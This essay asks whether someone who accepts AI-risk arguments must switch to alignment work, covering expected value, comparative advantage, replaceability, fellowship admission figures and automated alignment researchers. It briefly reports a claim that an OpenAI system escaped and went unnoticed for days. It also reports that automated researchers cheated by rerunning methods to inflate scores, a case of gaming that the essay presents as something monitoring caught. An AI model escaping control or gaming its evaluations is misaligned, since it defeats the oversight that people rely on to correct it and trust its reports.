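# Accepting the case for AI risk and not working on AI alignment: talent, motivation, other causes and depression

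## The argument for giving up other work for AI alignment

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Most of it is technical research. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting a very large network of numbers until its outputs score well on the training tasks, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. A system that scores well in training may have learned some other aim that shows only in new situations. Alignment researchers look for ways to detect such an aim, to prevent it, and to keep the system correctable if it appears anyway. AI safety work is the wider set of jobs that reduce catastrophic risk from AI, including alignment research, policy, operations, communication and funding. A lawyer who drafts rules for AI companies and a person who runs the payroll of a research group both do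 AI safety work without doing alignment research.

Interest in AI alignment jobs grew in the 2010s and 2020s, much of it among people connected with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Some people who came to believe that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe left other professions to help prevent it, while others who believed the same thing stayed in their jobs. Suppose a civil engineer in her thirties, who designs flood defences, has read enough to think the risk is serious. Does she have to give up a job she likes and is good at?

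In 2026, the engineer could easily find someone who says that AI risk is urgent. The AI researcher David Scott Krueger writes that an OpenAI system "went rogue and escaped" and that the company took days to notice, and he wants OpenAI to show that the system left no copy of itself running elsewhere. He also says that many people assume governments will do nothing about large-scale AI risk until a disaster comparable to Chernobyl forces them to. How far he is right about the danger is a separate question, since the engineer already accepts that it is serious and wants to know what she should do about it.

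### From large stakes to a change of career

In its simplest form the argument that she should change her work has three premises.

1. Advanced AI may cause a catastrophe, at worst the death of everyone alive.
2. People who do AI safety work can lower the probability of that catastrophe.
3. Few people do this work, so one more person makes a real difference.

Therefore she should leave her present job and do AI safety work.

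A rough headcount supports the third premise. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022, including 300 in technical research, and about 1,100 in 2025, including 600 in technical research. One reader objected that the count left out dozens of organisations and was probably much too low. Even a count several times larger would be small beside the roughly 690,000 full-time green jobs that official statistics gave for the United Kingdom alone in 2023, although "green jobs" is a loose category. But the field nearly tripled in three years, so the third premise was weaker in 2025 than in 2022.

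People who make the argument usually connect its premises by calculating expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In the following example, every number is invented except the rounded figure for world population.

Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone is 10 percent, and that a thousand extra workers, over their whole careers, would bring it down to 9.9 percent. That is a fall of a tenth of a percentage point, or 0.001. About 8 billion people are alive now. The thousand workers together therefore save, in expectation,

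0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 lives,

and an equal share for each worker is 8,000 lives. If the engineer's flood defences would save 200 lives over her career, AI safety work comes out forty times better. She would have to be less than a fortieth as productive as the average recruit before the flood defences overtook it.

The figure of 8,000 is an average, but her decision depends on marginal impact, the difference one more person makes given what others already do. The first researchers in a field tend to take the most promising problems, so a thousand people probably achieve less than twice what five hundred would. If each doubling of the workforce lowers the risk by the same amount, and the thousand recruits join a field of 1,100, the first recruit accounts for about 11,000 expected lives and the last for about 5,900. On the same assumption, if the field already employed 11,000 people,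 the next recruit would account for only about 1,100. The argument relies heavily on the third premise, which becomes weaker as more people join the field.

A more serious weakness is that nobody has measured the tenth of a percentage point, and it is hard to see how anybody could. If the thousand workers lowered the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point instead, each would save 80 lives in expectation, and the engineer would do better to stay with her flood defences. Reducing this guess by a factor of a hundred is therefore enough to reverse the advice. People who find the argument compelling tend to reply that the stakes are so large that it holds even under pessimistic guesses, but in this example it fails under some of them.

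That reply also invites the complaint that it is a Pascal's mugging. In the thought experiment of that name, a stranger promises an enormous reward, and the victim thinks the promise almost certainly false, but the reward is so large that an expected value calculation still favors handing over the wallet. *A response to Matthews on AI risk* recounts how people at a conference told the journalist Dylan Matthews that reducing AI risk would be enormously important even if the probability of success were arbitrarily small. Matthews took this for a Pascal's mugging, and the response grants that he had reason to. The complaint applies less to the worked example, in which a thousand workers together have a one in a thousand chance of preventing the catastrophe, so the engineer's share is one in a million. A voter in a national election usually has a smaller chance of deciding the result, and few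 people consider voting a Pascal's mugging. The complaint is stronger when someone offsets a shrinking probability by adding trillions of future people to the payoff. The example counts only people now alive, so the engineer can find it persuasive without having a view about the distant future.

### Is anyone neutral about AI?

*Longtermists Should Work on AI* (simeon_c and Amber Dawn, 2022), a post on the same forum, makes a blunter version of the argument that does rely on the distant future. A longtermist, in the post's sense, believes that most moral value lies in the future. She wants humanity to survive, and she wants whatever she values, such as happiness or knowledge, to start growing quickly and soon, because small early differences in growth rates compound. Small differences in how fast covid spread had large effects later in the same way. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable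 than humans, would affect both survival and growth. It might be misaligned and kill everyone, misaligned but benign, or aligned and able to speed up the growth of whatever people care about.

In the post's subtitle, Campos denies that there is any "AI neutral" scenario. He argues that AI will probably turn out either extremely good or extremely bad, and that hardly any plan for the long run can leave it out. The benign but misaligned machine is slightly at odds with this, and one commenter doubted that such a machine was possible. Campos therefore concludes, with above 75 percent confidence, that a longtermist who puts impact above everything else should, in most cases, work on AI. When a reader asked what share of longtermists should do so, leaving personal preferences aside, he answered at least 95 percent and probably nearer 99.

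Campos counts a very broad range of jobs as suitable, including executive assistants, fiction writers, people who build political influence and people who earn a lot of money. This breadth lets him argue that a poor fit will be rare, and that even most longtermists trained in biology should move. Stefan Schubert, another commenter, objected that earning money or designing websites can help with AI risk without being AI-related work, and Campos agreed. His claim is then closer to saying that people should choose their jobs for their effect on AI than that they should become alignment researchers. The engineer could satisfy it by keeping her job and donating part of her salary, if that was the most she could do.

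simeon_c and Amber Dawn address their post only to people who want to put impact first. They concede that it is fine for longtermists to stay out of AI for personal reasons, since most people value other things too and changing careers can require large sacrifices. But they warn that people who decline for personal reasons should not let motivated reasoning persuade them that the work they prefer also has the most impact. For example, an engineer who loves working on flood defences can give that as her reason, but she should be suspicious if she concludes soon after reading the post that flood defences are also the best way to help the world.

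Much of the disagreement under the post concerned the step from "AI will change everything" to "you should work on AI". A commenter called jooke observed that saying AI could radically change a problem is a far weaker claim than saying that working on AI is the best way to tackle it, and that the post defends only the weaker claim. Tom Shlomi, whose comment drew the most votes, accepted that AI would determine most of the value of the future, but thought that a person very well suited to preventing nuclear war might still reduce the overall danger more by doing that. *A pseudo mathematical formulation of direct work choice* expresses his point in symbols. If R is the size of a risk and T is the degree to which a given person can reduce it, she achieves roughly R × T. AI may have the largest R while some other risk has a much larger T for many individuals.

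Gideon Futerman raised a similar objection about tractability in general. If an AI catastrophe were a hundred times more likely than a biological one but ten thousand times harder to do anything about, the biological risk would be the better choice. Campos replied that only a hundredfold or thousandfold gap could outweigh the importance of AI, and that he thought such gaps unlikely. Thomas Kwa added that causes rarely differ in tractability by orders of magnitude. They may be right about whole causes, but how much one person can do may differ more from cause to cause. A diplomat with twenty years in arms control might be a hundred times more useful there than in a machine-learning laboratory. The reply to Futerman therefore doesn't answer Shlomi's objection, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 95 percent.

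### Reasons that leave the risk standing

A contributor to LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who think about AI risk, asked what reasons there might be not to make reducing that risk one's highest priority. Readers were to take three assumptions as given: high confidence in classical utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one that leads to the greatest balance of happiness over suffering), a risk of existential catastrophe from AI of more than roughly 10 percent, and a better than even chance of superintelligence within a hundred years. These assumptions include nearly everything that campaigners on AI risk ask people to accept.

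The first reason on the list is comparative advantage, meaning that AI may not be where you add the most, given your abilities and what others are doing. Next come other dangers that might be worse, chiefly pandemics and nuclear war, and the risk of futures that contain suffering on an enormous scale. The more exotic reasons are that adding up value may make no sense in an infinite universe, that we may be living in a simulation, and that a powerful AI might itself have great moral value, so its taking over would be less of a loss. Another is the Doomsday Argument, which infers from our own place in the order of births that vast numbers of later people are improbable, and so would shrink the future there is to save. Low tractability is also on the list, and one reply distinguished two versions of it. Someone might think that alignment will almost certainly be easy or almost certainly be impossible,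 so effort would change little. Or she might think that the work is premature, as research on facial recognition arguably was in the 1990s, and that resources would do more good later.

Of the reasons on that list, only comparative advantage depends on who is choosing. The others, if they are good reasons, apply to everyone.

*List of arguments against working on AI safety*, a page on a personal wiki, includes more arguments, but the engineer can't use most of them because she already accepts that the risk is serious. These include the claims that human-level AI is impossible, that AI will be safe by default, and that any sufficiently intelligent machine will discover true morality and act on it. She could still argue that the field may already have enough people, that the situation may be so hopeless that effort is wasted, or that the work may backfire by drawing more people into building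 powerful AI or by speeding up the race to build it. In the worked example, a chance of backfiring reduces the expected benefit. If the thousand workers have a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount, each of them saves 1,600 lives in expectation instead of 8,000.

The wiki's author thinks the only entry with any real strength is opportunity cost, the argument that some more pressing problem may exist. The author concedes this only in principle, with no particular problem in mind. The entry includes the useful observation that anyone who says AI safety is not the top priority believes something else is, so every argument on the page is in a sense about opportunity cost. It becomes a separate argument only when made by someone who thinks AI safety matters, as the engineer does.

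### Not the best use, not required, not possible now

Neither list allows for the answer that many people would give first, which is that they do not want to work on alignment and do not think they have to. On LessWrong, classical utilitarian assumptions rule this answer out. A classical utilitarian believes that the right act is the one with the best results, so she has a duty to take the job that has the best results. Most people are not classical utilitarians, and for them the three-premise argument needs three further premises to reach its conclusion.

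4. She would do more good in AI safety work than in any other work open to her.
5. She ought to take the work in which she would do the most good.
6. She is able to take it.

Someone who says that AI safety work is **not the best use** of her time denies premise 4. She may think that her skills suit other work better, that she could do more good on another problem, or, because she doubts premises 2 and 3, that the work achieves little or the field already has enough people. In each case she is making a prediction about results, and evidence can count against it. For example, if she tries a research project and does it unusually well, she has to reconsider.

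Someone who says that the work is **not required** of her denies premise 5. She can grant that she would be excellent at it and that thousands of expected lives depend on it, because an act can be good to do without being a duty. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory. Weighing her own unhappiness against the benefits would not help her, since one person's disappointment is tiny compared with 8,000 lives. If her attachment to her present life justifies her in refusing, it must do so by limiting what she can be morally required to do. This is an ethical claim, and new information about the state of the field will not settle it.

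The person for whom the work is **not possible now** denies premise 6. She may be ill, or have no savings and a parent to look after, or have applied for every opening without success. A commenter under simeon_c and Amber Dawn's post thought the real bottleneck was that there were too few jobs and projects for the many people who already wanted to work on AI safety. Such reasons are usually temporary. When she recovers or a job comes up, she still has premises 4 and 5 to accept or reject. The line between "cannot" and "could, at a terrible sacrifice" is blurred, and some people say one when they mean the other.

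The warning about motivated reasoning covers one way of confusing these reasons, which is presenting a preference as a judgement about impact. The opposite confusion also does harm. Someone with no aptitude for the work may call herself selfish for staying away, when premise 4 is simply false in her case, and someone who is ill may mistake her incapacity for a moral failing. People often express these different reasons in the same words. An engineer who says "I would be no good at alignment" may mean that a trial project went badly, that she does not want to leave her job, or that she has not slept properly for a month, and only the trial project is evidence about premise 4.

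## Comparative advantage: two workers, two jobs and limited talent

People who stay out of alignment research often say that their comparative advantage lies elsewhere. The phrase comes from trade theory, where it explains how a country can gain by making cloth and importing wine even if it makes both better than its neighbour does. In conversation it often just means "the thing I am good at". Benjamin Todd defined it more strictly for career choice in *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* (2018). He ran 80,000 Hours, which published the article and advises people who want to do as much good as they can with their careers.

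### Carlie and Dave

In Todd's example, two workers, Carlie and Dave, can each go into research or outreach. The table shows how many units of good each would produce in each job.

| | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If both jobs have room for any number of people, neither worker needs to consider the other's choice. Each does more good in outreach, so both should work there. Together they produce 7 + 4 = 11 units, compared with 8 in the next-best arrangement.

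Suppose each job needs one person and a second would add nothing. This is a crude version of diminishing returns, where each extra recruit adds less than the last. Carlie and Dave then have to take different jobs, and there are two ways to assign them.

- Carlie does outreach and Dave does research: 7 + 1 = 8 units.
- Carlie does research and Dave does outreach: 2 + 4 = 6 units.

So Dave should do research, even though he is worse at it than Carlie and would do four times as much good in outreach if the place were free. Moving him from outreach to research loses only 3 units of good, compared with 5 for Carlie.

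Todd calls outreach Dave's single-player advantage, meaning the job in which he would do the most good if he ignored the possibility of coordinating with anyone. Dave's comparative advantage is research, the job in which he adds most once Carlie's choice is taken into account. Personal fit differs from both. The EA Forum page *Personal fit* defines it as a person's productivity in a job divided by the average productivity of the other people likely to take that job. 80,000 Hours describes it more loosely as your chance of excelling in the job. Dave is 50 percent as productive as Carlie in research and 57 percent as productive in outreach, so his personal fit is also better in outreach, but he should still do research.

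Todd's labels may look reversed to a reader who has studied economics, because textbook comparative advantage depends on ratios. Dave gives up 4 units of outreach for each unit of research and Carlie gives up only 3.5, so by that definition Carlie has the comparative advantage in research. Todd's example depends on differences instead, because each job takes one whole person and the results are added. Ratios can matter more when the two jobs depend on each other. For example, running an event and marketing it are each useless without the other, so it may be more realistic to multiply the two outputs than to add them. Todd tries this in an appendix, and Dave still belongs in research, by 7 × 1 = 7 to 2 × 3 = 6. But the appendix values Dave's outreach at 3 units instead of the original 4. With 4, the products are 7 and 8, and Carlie should do the research. A change of one unit reverses the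 advice, and people choosing real careers don't know their own numbers nearly that precisely.

This assumes that Dave will go where he is needed. Suppose he takes the only outreach place whatever Carlie does, perhaps because he likes outreach or hasn't heard that research is short of people. Carlie would then add nothing in outreach and 2 units in research, so she should do research, and the pair would produce 6 units instead of 8. This holds only if Dave has already secured the place. If an employer could still choose between them and picked Carlie, she would produce 7 units in outreach, more than the pair's 6, even if Dave did nothing.

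Comparative advantage is therefore useful only to the extent that other people respond to one's choice. Todd thinks that effective altruists respond somewhat, since people hear which roles are hard to fill and a few are willing to fill them. He still advises starting from single-player advantage and adjusting it where there is evidence about other people, because a full calculation would require knowing how good everyone else is at every job. The comparison was easy in the early days of 80,000 Hours, when Todd and a man called Matt could each have run the organisation or taken a well-paid job and donated to it. They judged that Todd would run it better and that Matt could earn more, so they decided that Todd should run it and Matt should earn money to donate.

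Comparative advantage also applies to the choice between doing charitable work and donating. In another of Todd's examples, there are 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave, and each can either do charitable work or earn money to fund it. Each charitable worker costs $2. A Carlie produces 3 units of value or earns $4, and a Dave produces 1 unit or earns $2. If all the Daves earn, their $60 pays for 30 Carlies, who produce 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn instead, their $80 pays for the other 10 Carlies and all 30 Daves, who produce only 60. So in this example, the people who could earn more should do the charitable work. A good salary therefore doesn't by itself show that the civil engineer should keep her job and donate. She would also need to know how her earnings compare with those of the people who would otherwise do the safety work.

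### The next-best candidate

An alignment group that advertises a post usually has several applicants, so the engineer's decision also affects the other candidates. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the job about as well if she did not take it. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) imagines a doctor called Sophie who works for a charity in the developing world and saves ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, so if Sophie turned hers down, the charity would hire someone else, who might save nine. By taking the job, Sophie then saves only one extra life a week. MacAskill argues from this that many graduates would do more good by taking a lucrative job and giving away much of the money, since hardly anyone who took the job instead would do the same. He ranks careers by the good they do and explicitly leaves aside what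 anyone is obliged to do.

The figure of one life a week is correct only if Sophie's replacement would otherwise do nothing useful. MacAskill acknowledges in a footnote that the real situation can be much more complicated, and an example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose Sophie would produce 10 units of good a year in an alignment post and 6 in flood defences, while Ben, the next-best candidate, would produce 8 in the alignment post. The table gives the total good done under different assumptions about everyone else.

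| Assumption | She takes the post | She declines it |
|---|---|---|
| There is no Ben, and the post would stay empty | 10 | 6 |
| Ben would take the post, and would otherwise do nothing useful | 10 | 6 + 8 = 14 |
| Ben would take the post, and would otherwise do AI policy work worth 5 | 10 + 5 = 15 | 6 + 8 = 14 |
| Ben would otherwise do nothing useful, but her old firm can hire a successor worth 5 | 10 + 5 = 15 | 6 + 8 = 14 |

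The engineer's abilities are the same in every row, yet she should decline the post in one of them and take it in the other three. If Ben is available, her taking the post gains 2 units, because she is better at it than he is, plus the value of whatever Ben would do instead. She should take it if that total is more than flood defences lose when she leaves. Her successor at the firm also leaves a gap that someone else may fill, so one decision sets off a chain of moves. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called this the iteration effect.

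By the same arithmetic, she should sometimes take the job she does less well. Suppose that she would produce only 5 units in alignment, that the post would otherwise stay empty, and that her firm could still hire the successor who would produce 5 units. If she moves, the total is 5 + 5 = 10, and if she stays it is 6, so she should move even though she is better at flood defences. To argue from comparative advantage, she therefore has to say more than "I am better at something else". She also has to say who would do each job without her and what those people would do otherwise.

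West (2022), in *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, describes job candidates who make this mistake. They reason that they should stay at their company because they are the best in the world at tuning its obscure database and no charity needs anyone to tune it. They overlook how much anyone needs the work. Scarcity can also override the obvious match between a person and a job. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* gives an example from animal advocacy, in which one activist has a biology degree and long campaigning experience, and the other has a history degree and little experience. Normally the biologist should research meat substitutes and leave campaigning to the historian, even though the biologist is the better campaigner. But if the world had plenty of researchers and too few campaigners, both should campaign.

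Todd later apologised for 80,000 Hours' simple version of replaceability because it may have put people off jobs in high-impact organisations. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), he wrote that employers often can't find a suitable substitute at the same salary, that the top candidate may be much better than the next one, and that a displaced candidate can do good elsewhere. The idea did affect some readers badly. In *The bittersweetness of replaceability* (2015), Rieber recalls it as a "gut punch". She was training for research on infectious diseases, thought herself mediocre in the laboratory, and concluded that she would at best displace applicants about as good as she was.

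The engineer can get some of the numbers from the hiring manager. In an article for 80,000 Hours, Todd suggests asking how good the other candidates are, what they would do if they didn't get the job, and how large a yearly donation the organisation would accept in place of her work. If the answer to the last question is $20,000, she may be able to stay in engineering and donate that amount each year. The manager's answers are better evidence than her own impression of where she ranks, even if the manager flatters her because they want to hire her.

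### Unequal gifts

For some people, the painful part of this reasoning is having to rate their own ability. Kuhn's *Valuing intelligence* reproduces a comment from a reader of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, who felt like "pond scum" and asked how someone who wasn't particularly intelligent could stay sane in a culture that prizes intelligence above everything else. Alexander replied with a long essay about unequal gifts.

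Alexander (2015), in *The Parable of the Talents*, argues mostly from his own life. At school he won prizes for English essays that took him no real effort, but barely got a C-minus in calculus after trying as hard as he could. When he was six, his four-year-old brother moved up into his piano class and was soon the best student in it. Alexander practised, hated it and gave up, while his brother became a professional musician. He thinks he deserved neither the praise for English nor the blame for mathematics, because his ability in both was a matter of luck.

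He then applies this to the good he is failing to do. Ageing kills enormous numbers of people, and Alexander does no research on it. He had tried biology research a few times and found it very hard and miserable. He writes that if some people lack the aptitude for such work, he is entirely justified in doing a job he is good at, but if there is no such thing as aptitude, only hard work, he is "a monster" who shares the blame for more deaths than Canada has people. Someone who worries about AI and can't follow a machine-learning paper could make much the same argument.

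Alexander took comfort from a friend's remark that comparative advantage is inspiring because it proves that everyone can contribute, even someone who is worse than everyone else at everything. He could practise medicine and donate to researchers who have the talents he lacks, and he thinks that if he dug ditches for a living, he would give away a little of his earnings. In the parable that gives the essay its title, a master entrusts different sums to his servants and praises the two who invest theirs, although one started with less. Alexander also quotes Rabbi Zusya, who feared that God would ask him why he had not been Zusya, not why he had not been Moses.

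Alexander admits that the theory doesn't quite work in real life, and Todd's example shows one reason why. When a job needs only one person, a second adds nothing, however willing they are. But a person can still have done all that anyone could reasonably ask of them, and that is what matters for self-blame.

The essay helps less with choosing a job. Whether the engineer should try alignment depends on how productive she could become with training, whether or not any shortfall is innate. In the comments on the essay, an experienced mathematics teacher told Alexander that his trouble with calculus probably came from earlier bad teaching, and another reader described hating mathematics at school and then studying physics happily at thirty. The engineer can infer fairly little from a bad grade at sixteen about what she could do at thirty-five. The essay also doesn't distinguish finding biology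 hard from being miserable doing it. A gifted biologist who hated the laboratory couldn't use Alexander's excuse that he lacks the talent. She would have to argue that she has no duty to spend her life on work she hates.

### Fit among safety jobs, and advice that changed

In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), Richard Ngo defines personal fit as a combination of what people are really good at and what they really enjoy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what humans can.) He thinks the difference between a great fit and a mediocre one "swamps" the other differences in impact between most pairs of safety jobs, which include research, engineering, operations, politics and communications. He advises people to find out where they fit by doing concrete projects that quickly show them whether they are making progress, rather than only reading.

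Ngo gives no measurements, though the claim is plausible for a small field in which one good manager can rescue a project. The claim is also narrow, because he is writing for people who already agree that AGI safety is where they could have the most impact, and he compares safety jobs with one another. The engineer can cite him if she would rather run an alignment group's operations than do its research, but not if she would rather work on flood defences. Holden Karnofsky gives similar advice on timing in his blog, Cold Takes. He thinks it is bad to rush into an AI job that is a mediocre fit, and better to stay out and build skills until a great one comes up.

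A year before Ngo's post, tlevin (2022), in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, urged young effective altruists to try alignment research for a few months. tlevin argued that careers differ enormously in impact and that people can't tell whether they would be very good at something until they try it, so they should start with the most valuable job and work down the list, ruling out a job only on good evidence. tlevin suspected that many people skipped this step because they had friends who knew more about AI, and so decided that their own strengths must lie in policy or philosophy. Todd similarly warns that a skill can seem ordinary among one's friends and still be rare in the wider community.

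In May 2023 tlevin withdrew the conclusion. tlevin now thought most early-career people should try to contribute to AI governance, the work on laws, policies and institutions for AI, unless they had exceptional talent for alignment research or a very strong fit for something else. tlevin still stood by much of the reasoning, but governance had come to look more tractable and alignment research less so. A reader with the same talents would have received different advice eleven months apart, because the best job for someone depends partly on how useful the job is, and well-informed people change their minds about that. So somebody who followed the original post and then disliked research had not necessarily misjudged her abilities.

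### How many people want the jobs

The field had about 1,100 workers in 2025, and far more people would like to join it than the best-known entry routes can take. One such route is MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. MATS's *Summer 2026* page announces 120 fellows and 100 mentors for the June to August programme. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis on a separate website, gives 2,203 applications and 126 offers for that programme, an offer rate of 5.7 percent. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some appear in more than one row below.

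| Track | Applied | Offered a place | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

These figures cover one fellowship in one season, not hiring for permanent jobs. But they make it hard to believe that a good graduate can easily enter the field because it needs people. The mentors ranked 189 applicants, made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list, so anyone who declined a place probably had a willing replacement. The analysis doesn't show how much worse that replacement would have been.

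A rejection is weaker evidence about ability than it feels like. About 60 percent of those who passed the initial screen were rejected at the next stage, where a language model graded their materials. Research skills made up half the score for the empirical track, and the formula multiplied that part by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was distant from the work. An engineer with an excellent record in hydraulics would have lost 40 percent of her research score. That may be a sensible way to choose people for a summer project, but personal fit is about how productive someone would be over the long term.

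In its call for the winter 2027 programme, MATS still describes reducing the risks from powerful AI as one of the most "talent-constrained" challenges in the world. This is compatible with turning away nineteen applicants in twenty, because a field can have thousands of hopeful beginners and too few people able to supervise them. With 100 mentors for 120 fellows, MATS could hardly have taken many more beginners without finding more mentors. MATS has since moved to three programmes a year and added a track for people who want to found organisations or help the field grow. If every programme took 120 people, 360 would pass through each year, about a third of the field's size in 2025. That would probably make an additional junior researcher less valuable and people who can manage junior researchers more valuable.

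Operations, communication and policy are the usual candidates for neglected work. Longterm Wiki's *Field Building and Community* describes a talent pipeline that focuses too much on researchers and neglects operations, policy and organisational roles. In 2018, 80,000 Hours had the impression that operations skills were in short supply, and knew several people who could have done research but probably did more good in operations. It thought the need for researchers might be greater still, although the bar for success was higher than it looked. A wiki's judgement and an eight-year-old impression are thin evidence for choosing a career in 2026. The MATS figures don't settle the question either, but the policy track's lower rate of offers than empirical research suggests that someone who turns to policy because research is too competitive may find policy no easier to enter.

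### When the next-best candidate is a machine

By 2026 a newcomer's competitors included AI systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated alignment researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They assigned five at a time to each of ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is false. Each automated researcher searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score on several public tests and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the result on a test that the automated researchers had never seen.

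For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed an average of 85 percent of the gap over several runs, while the ideas of six human researchers averaged 20 percent. The best results were much closer, and Anthropic puts Claude's best method 20 percent ahead of the best human proposal.

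Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the conditions were uneven. Most of the humans submitted only one idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, whereas the automated figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so partly reflects luck. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have done better. But the ability to make 150 attempts is much of the machines' advantage. At the paper's rate of about $4 an hour each, five automated researchers working for 48 hours cost $960 in model use, excluding the hardware that trains the small models. One human working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour cost $1,200.

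Chen and colleagues also tested whether it helps to have people choose the direction of the research. They started 30 automated runs from a human researcher's idea and let the system choose the direction for another 30, and the two groups reached similar scores. Both groups drew on literature written by humans, so the result doesn't show that human ideas are useless. But it suggests that an experienced person's hunch about where to begin adds little on a problem with a good test.

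People are therefore left mostly with work that lacks such a test. They have to decide which faults matter, build tests for them and notice new faults. They also have to check the automated researchers, because monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues propose that humans choose or build the tests, machines search for promising methods and humans refine the results. They warn that their findings may not carry over to open-ended research in which errors are hard to detect. Even there, AI may soon do some of the work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) took up the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open question in that area, how to train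 a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

Automated researchers add a third worker to Todd's example of Carlie and Dave, one who is cheap and very productive at one kind of research. Humans who were better at that research than at anything else may now have their comparative advantage in something they do less well, such as designing tests or persuading a ministry to require them. A newcomer will also find it harder to learn where she fits. Ngo's advice to begin with projects that give quick feedback was sensible in 2023, but quick feedback also lets automated researchers improve, so success on such a project is weaker evidence of whether anyone will need her in five years. She may have to do such projects anyway, since people who have never trained a model will struggle to judge a machine's report on having trained one.

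It is unclear how many human researchers the field will need. If one person can direct fifty automated researchers, each recruit might achieve far more than before, or a few experienced people might do all the directing and leave little for beginners. Chen and colleagues measured scores on ten faults and did not study hiring, so the engineer can't infer the answer from their results.

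## Personal motivation: one researcher who moved into AI policy and one who left AI safety

A person can be good at alignment research and still not want to do it. Suppose the civil engineer tries a few projects and does well but is bored. Her boredom could matter to her decision in three ways, and each supports a different conclusion.

Boredom could make her less productive, because bored people tend to work fewer hours, read less than they need to and leave sooner. How much this matters depends on how much better the new job is. In the earlier worked example, AI safety work was so far ahead of flood defences that boredom would hardly matter. But if she could expect to save 240 lives in AI safety and 200 in flood defences, losing a fifth of her output would reduce the 240 to 192, and she would save more lives by staying where she was. Leaving early is probably a bigger danger than working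 slowly, because newcomers spend much of their first year or two learning and may achieve very little if they then quit.

Boredom could also be evidence that she isn't suited to the work. Interest and ability often go together, because people practise what they enjoy and enjoy what they are good at. But if she has done a trial project under realistic conditions, the result already reflects any effect boredom had on her work, so she shouldn't mark herself down again for being bored.

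Or spending thirty years bored might be bad in itself, even for someone whose work is excellent. Low productivity and poor fit are reasons to doubt that alignment is the best use of her time. But if a tedious working life justifies her in refusing, it does so because there is a limit to what morality can require of her.

### How Jess Whittlestone came to AI policy

Benjamin Todd thinks people give too much weight to what interests them now. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026, interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi asked what he would say to listeners who want to do good but don't find AI very interesting, and he answered partly with the story of Jess Whittlestone. As a philosophy student at Oxford, Whittlestone was most interested in the philosophy of mind and wanted to continue as a philosopher, but she couldn't see how to have a large impact that way. She explored policy and nonprofits, joined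 the Behavioural Insights Team, which advises British government departments, and then moved into AI ethics and policy. Todd says she now finds the subject very interesting because she has acquired the skills, sees why the work matters and likes her colleagues.

*Meet the Researcher* (2021), an interview by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), lists her first-class degree in mathematics and philosophy and her doctorate in behavioural science from Warwick. She began working on AI policy in 2018, according to TIME, and held posts at two Cambridge research centres. In March 2022 she became Head of AI Policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank concerned with extreme risks. TIME later put her on its list of the hundred most influential people in AI.

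The story shows that someone can give up a subject she loves and become absorbed in another. It is weaker evidence that people will become interested in whatever work has the most impact. Whittlestone told TIME that she had "always been interested in how we make better decisions on a societal level". If so, behavioural science, advising government and AI policy were all close to something she already cared about, and the subject she gave up was one of several interests. She was also unusually committed to having an impact. Before her doctorate she played a key role in developing 80,000 Hours' coaching and research, according to *Jess Whittlestone*, a profile on the effective altruism website. The engineer may have no such commitment to keep her going through the dull part of a new subject.

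Todd says 80,000 Hours has seen many people try a new field and come to find it interesting. A careers organisation is more likely to hear from them than from people who tried AI policy for a year, disliked it and went back to their old jobs. Measuring how often people become interested in a new field after working in it would require tracking everyone who switched.

### Do people find their interests or develop them?

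Psychologists have studied whether people's beliefs about interests affect how they respond to new subjects. In *Implicit Theories of Interest*, O'Keefe, Dweck and Walton (2018) ran five studies with 470 participants. They distinguished a fixed theory, that interests already exist and a person has to discover them, from a growth theory, that interests develop. In the early studies, students who identified with either technical subjects or the humanities read one article from each area. Those with a fixed theory were less interested in the article outside their own area.

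The last study is closer to the engineer's situation. O'Keefe and colleagues led some students to think of interests as fixed and others to think of them as developing over time, then showed them an entertaining video about black holes. Most were fascinated. The students then read a difficult scientific article about black holes. Interest fell in both groups, but it fell further among those led to think of interests as fixed. They may have taken the difficulty as a sign that the subject wasn't their passion.

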